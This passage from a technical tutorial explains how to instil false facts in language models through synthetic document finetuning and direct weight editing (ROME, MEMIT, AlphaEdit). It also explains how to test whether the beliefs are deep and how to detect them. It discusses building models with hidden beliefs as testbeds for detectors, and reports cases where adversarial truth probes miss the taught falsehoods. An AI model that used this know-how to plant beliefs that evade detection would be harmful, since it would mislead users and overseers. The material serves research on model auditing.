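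The wording of the documents can also lead a model to reveal the taught fact. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named that fact, probably because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than web text does. The instructions for the generating model should include a rule against presenting the fact as unexpected.

### Traces in the activations

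A finetuned model's activations can reveal what it was trained on, even when it answers an unrelated question normally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after finetuning. They subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. When they translated the average difference back into words for a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations while it was writing made it produce text similar to its training documents.

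They then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to identify what 33 finetuned models had been trained for. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others had undergone other kinds of narrow training. With the activation results and five questions to each model, GPT-5 identified the general aim in 91% of cases. Without them, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

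Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they removed the average difference from the finetuned models' activations. The loss on the finetuning documents rose in all three models. On ordinary web text it fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the constant representation of baking had been making their predictions on that text worse. The result for Gemma on web text was unclear, because replacing almost any part of its activations raised the loss.

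Mixing web text into the training data also helps here. One web document for every ten synthetic ones weakened the traces considerably, and with two web documents for each synthetic one, the text produced by adding the difference was close to normal. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the traces but also lowered the model's belief in the false facts. The right amount therefore depends on the model, and the experimenter has to test recall and spillover together.

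These traces matter most to researchers who build models with hidden beliefs to test methods of detecting those beliefs. If the traces are artificially strong, a method may look better than it would on a model that acquired the same belief in some other way. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

### Limiting how far the weights move

The oldest remedy acts on the weights during training. Zhu and colleagues started in 2020 from the goal itself: learn the new facts while the loss on all the other facts rises by no more than a small amount. Checking every other fact at every step would be far too slow, so they limited the change in the weights instead:

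$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{x \in M} L(x; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_0\|_\infty \le \delta$$

Here $M$ is the set of new facts, $L(x;\theta)$ is the loss on fact $x$, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and $\|\theta - \theta_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single weight. In practice, the program takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves any weight that is more than $\delta$ from its starting value back to that limit. With a learning rate of 0.00003 and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, a weight that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit at about the fourth step.

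The constraint protected much of BERT's old knowledge. Its main drawback is that limiting the size of a weight change does little to control which answers are affected. An update that alters only answers about Zorvathine can have the same largest weight change as one that alters answers about all metals. The KL penalty that Slocum and colleagues tried works more directly because it limits changes in the model's predictions, though only on the texts included in the penalty.

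The pruning method of Sun and colleagues is similar to Zhu's, but it undoes the largest changes instead of capping them. Neither experiment tested both methods, so it is unclear which keeps more of the new fact for the same reduction in spillover.

### Measuring spillover

The following procedure covers the forms of spillover described above.

1. Start with control facts at different distances from the target, and add questions that share words with the training texts, unrelated requests with possible trigger words, and some invented things the model should still call fictional.
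2. Keep the control questions that the original model reliably gets right, and ask it those again to see how many answers change by chance.
3. Train a comparison model with the same settings and the same amount of text, but on documents about something true that the model already knows. The subject and style should be as close as possible to those of the real training data, because the mathematics problems in the probing experiment show that a change of subject alone can have an effect.
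4. Give both finetuned models the same control questions at several points during training, along with the held-out questions about the new fact.
5. Count the questions on which the two models differ, in both directions.

Suppose there are $n = 400$ control questions, each about a different fact. The comparison model alone is right on $b = 26$ of them, and the model taught about Zorvathine alone is right on $c = 10$. The estimated spillover and its standard error are

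$$d = \frac{b - c}{n} = 4\% \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 1.5\%$$

The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 7%, so the new fact probably did some damage. The net figure of 16 questions also understates the change, since the models differ on 36. If the original model answers 20 questions differently on a second attempt, many of those 36 differences are due to chance.

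6. Read the wrong answers before choosing a remedy. If they mention Zorvathine or melting in the cold, add web text and a masked tag, or rewrite the most surprising sentences with stepping stones. If they are ordinary mistakes about other metals, add familiar facts in the same question format and lower the learning rate. If the model has started to believe in orrenite, try including ordinary chats and documents about true facts. Then repeat the whole test, including recall, because most of these remedies can also weaken the fact itself.

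## Testing whether the model uses and defends the fact

A model can answer every held-out question about Zorvathine correctly and still recommend Zorvathine bolts for a walk-in freezer. It can also back down when a user asks whether it is sure. Recall tests miss both failures because they use direct questions and score only the first answer. In October 2025 Slocum and colleagues published a broader set of tests for belief depth, which they divide into three properties. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in work only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny and challenge. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

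### Tests on a false fact about cakes

One of their false facts is that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The table shows how each test applies to this fact.

| Property | Test | Sign that the model believes the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Write the code for a smart oven | The program heats the oven to 450 °F for cakes |
| Generality | Describe the safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen | The rules assume 450 °F ovens |
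| Generality | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment | The estimate assumes the wear that 450 °F causes |
| Robustness | Answer after a system prompt warns of finetuning on something false and asks for first principles | The answer is still 450 °F |
| Robustness | Find what is false in a text that recommends 450 °F | The model doesn't object to the temperature |
| Robustness | Debate the temperature with Claude 4 Sonnet for four turns | The model still says 450 °F at the end |
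| Internal representation | Apply a truth probe to the statement | The probe classifies 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false |

The bakery budget is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. The question doesn't mention baking temperatures. Slocum and colleagues explain that, to use the false fact, the model has to reason that hotter ovens wear out sooner and so cost more to maintain.

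The final estimate is weak evidence of whether a model believes the fact, so a judge has to read the reasoning. In another example, the false fact was that traders unconsciously prefer prices related by Fibonacci ratios, and the task was to estimate the tuition income of certain finance courses. A model with the false fact in its prompt estimated $23 million and cited the fact as a reason for demand, while a model whose weights the researchers had edited directly estimated $23.4 million without using it.

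The judging rules also differ between tests, so a score of 70% on one is not equivalent to 70% on another. For practical tasks, the judge had to mark an answer as ambiguous unless it clearly showed knowledge of one version of the fact. For questions about consequences, an answer that didn't mention the false fact usually counted as belief in the true one.

### Results for three methods and four classes of fact

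Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B their 24 false facts one at a time, using three methods: prompting, direct editing and synthetic document finetuning (SDF). For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which the next section explains.

Prompted and SDF models both used the false facts in practical tasks and when reasoning about consequences. For example, a false belief about gravity affected one model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Models edited with AlphaEdit often learned one aspect of a fact but rarely used it elsewhere.

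In the robustness tests, the warning about false finetuning barely lowered SDF models' belief in the fact but substantially lowered prompted models' belief. In debates, prompted models often gave up the fact, while SDF models tended to defend it with details from their training documents.

How well SDF worked depended on the class of fact:

- **Events after the knowledge cutoff.** The models used and defended the false version. As explained earlier, this is weak evidence for SDF.
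- **Events before the cutoff and subtle technical claims.** The models used these facts in tasks, usually failed to spot the error in the critique test, and mostly held their position in debate. These results are the best evidence of deep belief, because the original model had learned something that contradicted the claims.
- **Egregious facts.** The models used these less in practical tasks and often identified them as false when asked to criticise a text. They did worst when they saw full descriptions of the true and false versions side by side and had to choose the likelier one.

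The debates were less demanding than they sound. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment removing abortion protections, but one SDF model had learned that they narrowly approved it. Claude mostly argued that a 52% to 48% result was too close to justify an immediate ban, which the model could answer without giving up its claim that the amendment passed. Claude would have tested the belief harder by citing the real result.

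### More thinking did not weaken the belief

A model that has learned a false fact might notice the contradiction if it has time to think. To test this, Slocum and colleagues taught six facts to Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers. Two facts were egregious, two were subtle and two were about events before the cutoff. The researchers made the model think more in four ways: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, telling it to think for between five seconds and a working day, and enforcing an exact number of tokens. The instructions also told it to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions.

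None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the false facts. In one answer, the model wrote that 350 °F is common advice but still chose 450 °F. Models switched between the true and false versions during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and some of those switches were from true to false.

The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, because the model began to repeat itself, so it doesn't show how models that can reason productively for much longer would behave. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning firmly held facts. If future training rewards this, the result could change.

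### Truth probes

A truth probe, like the one in the experiment on neighbouring beliefs, scores a statement as true or false from the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues fitted theirs on 200 statements that say which category a real thing belongs to, such as whether a certain name is that of a company or a plant. They used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate true statements from false ones. They then used the probe on two-option questions about the taught facts. A question counted as a success for the false fact only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

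SDF facts usually passed this test, except for the most egregious ones. Facts given in a prompt usually passed too, even though prompted models often abandoned them when challenged, so passing a standard probe is weak evidence of deep belief. Adding the warning about false finetuning made the probe more useful, because it lowered scores more for prompted facts than for SDF facts.

An adversarial probe is a stricter test than a standard probe, which is trained only on ordinary statements. The adversarial probe is also trained on taught facts, so it can use any difference that sets the false ones apart. The researchers taught 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B through synthetic documents, and added 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. They fitted the probe to statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. If the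 probe still classified a taught falsehood as true, it had found no general linear pattern that exposed the falsehood.

The adversarial probes caught most of the false facts, but they missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The post-cutoff misses are unsurprising, since the model had no earlier knowledge that contradicted those facts. The three pre-cutoff misses are more impressive because those facts contradicted the model's pretraining data. However, the 95% Wilson interval for three out of five is 23% to 88%, so the share of pre-cutoff facts that the probes would miss in a larger sample is very uncertain.

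A probe can detect a false fact even if the model fully accepts it. Suppose activations contain one number for truth, $t$, and another for how surprising the source made the claim sound, $s$. The probe could use $t - s$ as its score:

| Statement | $t$ | $s$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true statement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary false statement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taught false fact that the model accepts | 1 | 1 | 0 |

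The taught fact has the same truth value as an ordinary true statement, but the probe groups it with false statements because of $s$. Something like this may have happened in the experiment. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text does, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal or hypothetical a claim seemed.

The model also learned the 20 true facts from synthetic documents, so that the probe could not identify false facts merely by detecting recent synthetic training. Without these true facts, the probe caught more of the facts about events before the cutoff. The researchers also left ordinary web text out of this training to save computation, which probably made the taught facts easier to detect.

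Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, to look for signs of disbelief. It translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they make the model more likely to produce later. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer that relied on the false fact. These words were prominent in the original model when it had a false fact in its prompt. In a model finetuned on a false fact, they were prominent for other false facts but not for the taught one. In the prompt-conditioned model, which accepts facts placed in a tag, they were about as prominent for a false fact as for a true one. Yet that model backed down when challenged more often than models finetuned on a single fact, so a model may not defend a claim even if it shows no internal signs of treating it as false.

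### Whether there is a belief to measure

A sceptic can object that a language model has no definite belief about the temperature for baking a cake, only many separate tendencies to say 350 °F or 450 °F in different situations. If so, we would expect the tests to disagree, and they sometimes do. For example, the model that used the false law of gravity in physics problems rejected the same law when asked to criticise it.

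In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict its behaviour. They note that human beliefs can be vague too. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but the vaguer belief still helps to predict where they will look for it.

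Under this definition, a model can partly believe a fact, and disagreement between tests shows where the belief stops predicting the model's behaviour. Averaging the test results would hide that disagreement. Someone who wants a model to act on a fact in a coding task should therefore test it on coding tasks instead of relying on a probe or a debate.

### Whether the model is playing a role

Models readily interpret a description of a situation as an instruction to play along. Smith and colleagues argue that this concern remains with SDF, since researchers have to check a finetuned model's beliefs in much the same way as any other model's. An SDF model that is only playing a role should drop the false fact when told to say what it really thinks, or when playing along would hurt someone.

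Slocum and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing SDF models with a model told to pretend that the fact was true. The pretending model scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, which shows that these questions can't distinguish belief from role-play. When the researchers also told the models to scrutinise their answers, the pretending model did poorly, whereas the SDF models mostly kept to the fact. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model used the false fact much less than the SDF model did for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. However, a model that gives harmful advice when role-playing would pass this harm test without believing the fact.

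Another experiment trained models on chats that began with an instruction to act as if a false description were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the models no longer showed the false belief. In contrast, labelling every synthetic document as false weakened belief only in egregious facts. This difference between training in an explicit role and SDF would be hard to explain if SDF taught only a role.

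Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured what happens inside a model during role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and tested false claims people believed at the time, such as that an invisible ether carries light. They presented a claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

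The table compares finetuning on 300 answers in character with character training and with training that produces emergent misalignment. Character training first teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then finetunes it on self-descriptions. In emergent misalignment, narrow finetuning makes a model behave harmfully across many subjects. On the probe scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

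| Training | Shift towards true on the probe | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The simplest finetuning produced convincing characters, but the models rarely defended the characters' beliefs, and the models' activations hardly changed. Facts taught with SDF usually do much better on both measures. The comparison is indirect because Sturgeon and colleagues did not test SDF, and the last row of the table uses different claims, many of them about historical atrocities. The table also shows that a probe is needed alongside the behavioural tests, because models defended slightly more claims after character training than after emergent misalignment, but the shift on the probe was less than half as large.

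Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt describing a character changed the model's activations little, while the prompts used by Slocum and colleagues made a standard probe classify false facts as true. The results probably differ because Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for one particular claim.

### Whether the belief depends on the context

Smith and colleagues also argue that a model's beliefs change with its context far more than those of a person or an animal. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. When they gave it obviously fictional roles, it almost always returned to its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They expect a belief's stability to depend mostly on what the belief is about, and less on whether it came from pretraining or finetuning.

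A taught fact that is tied to its training context should disappear when the language, task or setting changes. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on English documents gave the false answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Inserting up to ten distracting clauses into a question also made no difference.

Apparently reliable evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed description of the true version, SDF models often gave up the false one. The original model was about as easy to sway in the opposite direction. It often accepted a false fact when the search results supported it, even though it had learned the truth in pretraining. The SDF models' reversals therefore don't show that their belief was shallow. A fair test has to compare the taught fact with a true fact from pretraining under equally strong contrary evidence.

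*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides some evidence from models' beliefs about themselves. Models trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" more often, and those trained to believe they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. The beliefs persisted when the models took on other roles. But models trained to believe they were unlovable showed no clear change in behaviour, so a belief that persists across roles may still have little influence on what the model does.

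### How much testing each purpose needs

Someone who only wants a model to answer questions about Zorvathine can skip most of these tests. Each row of the table adds to the tests in the rows above it.

| Purpose | Minimum tests to add |
|---|---|
| Lookup tool | Recall, control facts and a simple "Are you sure?" |
| Assistant that gives advice | Practical tasks and questions about consequences that don't state the fact, with strict grading |
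| Agent that can search the web | Tasks with tools, and search results that contradict the taught fact and a comparable true one |
| Research model that has to act on a false belief | A warning about false finetuning, a critique, a debate, long reasoning and a harm test, plus tasks like those in the planned experiment |
| Research model for testing methods that detect hidden beliefs | Standard and adversarial probes, with some taught true facts for comparison, and a check for over-mention |

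One task for an assistant could be choosing materials for a cold store from a list that includes Zorvathine. Testers should also challenge a research model with the truth, for example by citing a chemistry handbook as evidence that no such metal exists.

The tests from the second row on need a floor and a ceiling, as recall tests do. For research models, the most important comparison is a copy without the finetuning that is told to pretend it believes the fact. If this copy scores as high as the finetuned model, the test doesn't distinguish belief from role-play.

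At least one test should play no part in developing the method. Slocum and colleagues refined their documents and settings on Llama 3 70B, which also scored highest. Gemma and Qwen3 models sometimes scored about 20 points lower on the multiple-choice and side-by-side tests. The researchers could not tell whether Llama is easier to teach or they had fitted the method to it.

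## Finetuning compared with direct editing of the weights

Finetuning changes the weights in many small steps, without anyone choosing in advance which weights will store the fact. Direct editing, a kind of knowledge editing, identifies where to store the fact and computes the change to those weights. It needs only one sentence about Zorvathine and takes a few seconds. The best editing methods and careful finetuning score similarly on questions that ask for the fact itself. However, edited facts are harder for the model to reason with, and a long series of edits can ruin the model.

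### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most direct editors change the MLP layers. Each of these layers multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W$. Editors treat the vector that enters $W$ as a key $k$ and the vector that comes out as a value:

$$v = Wk$$

At the last token of "Zorvathine", the key identifies the metal, and the value adds whatever the layer associates with that metal. To change the fact, an editor changes $W$ so that the same key produces a different value.

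Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to look for the layers that do this. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual sentences and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restored one activation at a time from the clean run. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 points. At that position, the MLP layers mattered much more than the attention layers.

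### ROME step by step

In the same paper, Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes $W$ in one middle layer. The fact must have a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "Zorvathine", "melts when" and "cooled".

1. **Find the key.** The program puts about 50 short random texts in front of the name and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the name's last token. The average is $k_*$.
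2. **Find the value.** With the weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the layer's output until the model continues "Zorvathine melts when" with "cooled". A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Zorvathine is a" close to what they were. The result is $v_*$.
3. **Change the matrix.** The new matrix has to turn $k_*$ into exactly $v_*$ while changing the output for other keys as little as possible:

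$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so $C$ records which directions are common among other keys. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one and the same form as a rank-1 LoRA on a single matrix.

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the first number of a key stand for "metal" and the second for "unusual name". Iron then has the key $(1, 0)$ and Zorvathine $(1, 1)$. In the values, let the first number favour the answer "heated" and the second "cooled". The original matrix gives $(1, 0)$, or "heated", for both metals, and the value wanted for Zorvathine is $(0, 1)$. If the sample text contains nine keys like iron's and one key $(0, 1)$, then $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1/9, 1)$.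 The formula gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{9} & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Zorvathine's value is now exactly $(0, 1)$. Iron's is $(0.9, 0.1)$, so the model should still output "heated". Without $C$ in the formula, iron's value would have been $(0.5, 0.5)$. However, protecting common keys makes the edit change the values of rare ones more. The key $(0, 1)$, which has nothing to do with metals, used to produce $(0, 0)$ and now produces $(-0.9, 0.9)$.

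ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction. The model would need a second edit to answer which metal melts when cooled, much as finetuning needs sentences that state the fact in both orders.

### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND

MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, no longer required each new key to produce exactly the right value. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new keys together:

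$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to $W$, $K_1$ contains the new facts' keys, $R$ is the difference between the wanted and the current values, and $C_0$ is a weighted version of $C$. A larger weight protects old knowledge more. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters). After MEMIT inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of rewordings correctly. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left only 21% of the edited answers correct.

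Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect old knowledge more strictly. They estimate which directions the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts hardly use, and project the change onto those directions. With $P$ as the projection and $K_p$ as the keys from earlier edits, the change becomes

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P\,(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

In the example, suppose the protected keys are all like iron's. Only the second column of $W$ can then change, and leaving aside AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, the new matrix is

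$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Zorvathine again gets $(0, 1)$, but iron now keeps exactly $(1, 0)$. The guarantee covers only the protected keys. It is approximate in practice because real keys leave few directions completely unused.

MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale (2021)*, trains small networks to turn the ordinary finetuning gradient for a new fact into a more targeted weight change, which the editor applies in a single step.

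### Editing scores and ripple effects

Papers on editing usually report three scores:

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Whether the edited prompt gets the new answer | "Zorvathine melts when" |
| Generalisation | Whether rewordings get it too | "To turn solid Zorvathine into liquid, it must be" |
| Specificity, or locality | Whether other subjects keep their old answers | "Iron melts when" |

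The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, $3/(1/E + 1/G + 1/S)$, so one bad score pulls it down sharply.

These scores can overstate how well the edited model answers questions. CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a probability of 2% is enough if the old answer is at 1%. A model so damaged that it ranks the two answers at random would score about 50%. Many tests also give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even where it would have written different ones. When *The Mirage of Model Editing (2025)* let models write their own answers, every editing method it tested scored lower.

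None of the three scores tests whether the model draws consequences from an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models (2023)* introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. For example, if an edit gives a company a new owner, the model's answer about the country where the company's owner lives should change too. Editing methods often failed such tests, and putting the new fact in the prompt did best.

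An edit can succeed even when the model doesn't use the meaning of the sentence. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand? (2025)* edited models with either a statement or its negation, then asked about one or the other. The models tended to produce the same target answer in every combination. Finetuning on plain statements has a similar weakness, as Zhang and colleagues' negation ratio showed.

### Head-to-head comparisons

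Early papers compared editors with weak versions of finetuning. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) changed finetuning by computing the loss only on the answer, adding versions of each prompt with random words in front, and mixing in facts that should stay the same. The table gives scores on CounterFact, with the results for ROME and MEMIT taken from their original papers.

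| Task and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, plain finetuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| One fact, improved finetuning | 98.6 | 87.3 | 69.0 | 83.1 |
| One fact, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| 10,000 facts, plain finetuning | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| 10,000 facts, improved finetuning | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| 10,000 facts, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

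ROME was clearly better than finetuning for one fact, but finetuning did about as well as direct editing for 10,000. Most of the improvement with 10,000 facts came from including unchanged facts in the training data, which raised the overall score from 63.7 to 86.5. Training only three early layers raised it further, to 91.1. The improved finetuning scored higher than both ROME and MEMIT on zsRE, another standard test, which scores the answer itself.

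In the run with 10,000 facts, finetuning made the model's writing very repetitive. Its fluency score was 352, compared with 622 for the original model and 620 for MEMIT. Adding a loss on Wikipedia text raised fluency to 609, while the overall editing score fell only slightly, to 84.8.

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and Xie, 2024) set a harder task. The model was given one simple example of each desired behaviour, such as a sentence naming the capital of Mauritius, and then tested on more complex text, such as a paragraph in which the capital comes up. The edited model could differ only slightly from the original. On Pythia, a family of open models, LoRA beat both full finetuning and MEMIT. Hewitt and colleagues got even better results with a different kind of model, which keeps a separate vector for each sense of a word. They finetuned about ten of those vectors per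 example.

Finetuning's poor early reputation is probably due to the order of training. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing (2025)* blames flaws in how earlier studies implemented finetuning. *KLOD (2026)* explains that those studies optimised the model on one fact before moving to the next. The improved method goes through all the facts in small batches and trains only a well-chosen part of the network. It outperformed the leading editing methods and worked with 100,000 edits and on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

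Not every recent comparison favours finetuning. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)* tested models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It compared direct editing with finetuning that limits how far the weights move. When both methods had similar side effects, direct editing carried over to rewordings much better, while finetuned models mostly learned the training wording. But limiting weight changes is only one way to protect old knowledge, and the result may not hold for finetuning on varied examples.

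### What follows from an edited fact

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) compared full finetuning, LoRA and ROME on small models with 31 million parameters, trained from scratch on fully controlled data. The data consisted of artificial facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. In the simplest setting, a rank-32 LoRA could change a single fact with little damage to the rest, while ROME failed about 5% of the time. Making ten different changes at once required a LoRA of at least rank 64.

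In a second setting, each subject had two attributes that always matched. ROME changed the first attribute every time, but the second changed to match in only 90% of cases. In a third setting, the facts formed chains like "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". After an edit to Mary's employer, the model almost never changed its answer about where she lived, whichever editing method was used.

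This result shows that changing one stored fact need not change others that depend on it. That may be why the AlphaEdit models of Slocum and colleagues rarely used their edited facts in other tasks, since a direct editor receives only the short statement, whereas synthetic documents spell out many of its consequences. The result doesn't show that finetuning can't teach consequences, because the finetuning data repeated each changed fact 250 times instead of giving varied examples. The models had also seen every subject's home during training, and their limited capacity suggests that they stored much of this information separately instead of deriving it from the employer.

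### Thousands of edits in a row

A developer who corrects a model every week needs earlier edits to survive later ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this with WikiBigEdit, a set of about 506,000 questions based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy with ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE, an editor that keeps its changes in separate weights, lasted longer but fell back to the original model's accuracy within 10,000 updates.

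LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then got worse. Averaging the adapter's weights with earlier ones after each batch of updates prevented most of this forgetting. Retrieval did better than any change to the weights, except on questions that combined two facts. The comparison favours LoRA somewhat, because it made ten passes over each large batch, while ROME has to insert facts one by one. Thede and colleagues also did not test AlphaEdit.

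Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, identified two likely causes of the collapse. The first is overfitting. The original Llama 3 8B assigned an average probability of 49% to facts it had already learned, while the edited models assigned 75% to 99% to edited facts, depending on the editing method. The second is that the edited matrices keep growing. After thousands of edits with MEMIT, their norm, a measure of overall size, was more than ten times its original value. The model makes a prediction by adding up vectors from its layers, and the five edited layers then supplied about 85% of the total size of those vectors, which left the other layers little influence.

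Their method, ENCORE, stops step 2 of the edit as soon as the new answer is the most probable one, and adds a penalty on changes to the matrix. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 8B had these CounterFact scores:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

MEMIT's scores match those of a model with random preferences. ENCORE also preserved performance on six general benchmarks. But its specificity of 60% is far below the 89% that Fang and colleagues measured for the unedited model, so the edits changed many neighbouring facts, which the benchmarks did not detect.

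Researchers are still working on this problem. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse (2026)* describes a method that remained stable over 20,000 edits, whereas *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit (2026)* found that most of the editors it compared performed poorly by 6,000. Finetuning facts one at a time isn't a safe alternative, since O'Neill and colleagues' models forgot most of what they had learned after only twenty facts. Their test was stricter, however, so these counts don't show which approach causes faster forgetting.

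### Where the old fact goes

A model edited to say that Marie Curie discovered krypton may still contain the information that she discovered radium. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this with a mask that sets selected entries of the edited weight matrix to zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits, then applied it to edits it had not been trained on, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

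| Editor | Share of the edited layer's weights set to zero | Unseen edits after which the model again preferred the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 10% to 15% | 68% to 82% |
| MEMIT | 5% to 9% | 70% to 78% |

Before masking, the edited models almost never preferred the old answer. The mask had no information about the individual unseen facts, so most of the old answers must have remained somewhere in the model. However, the test edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, and the mask might work less well on other relations.

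Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention. In two of the models, the edited layer produced an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers attended to it so strongly that it overwhelmed the original fact. The later MLP layers processed the old fact much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. When the researchers kept the mask on during new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME seems to depend on the same weights for many different facts.

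This fits the growing matrices that Gupta and colleagues found, and it may explain why edited models often fail to apply the consequences of an edit. If the edit only masks the old fact at one point, a question that reaches the fact by another route can still get the old answer. The experiment covered only ROME and MEMIT, so AlphaEdit and MEND may work differently. It also doesn't show that finetuning erases more, and the finetuned models of Davidson and colleagues often accepted both the old and the new version of a fact.

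There is no old fact about zorvathine to recover. But if the same mechanism is at work, masking an edit about it would probably restore the model's general prediction that metals melt when heated.

### Choosing between them

Direct editing has advantages over finetuning. It needs no training set, so nobody has to write or check 24 examples or thousands of documents. A ROME edit to a 4096 by 4096 matrix consists of two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total. A developer can store these and subtract the edit later, and knows exactly which matrix changed. Researchers can also use editing to study how models store facts. Meng and colleagues designed ROME for this purpose, and say that it isn't meant for large-scale training.

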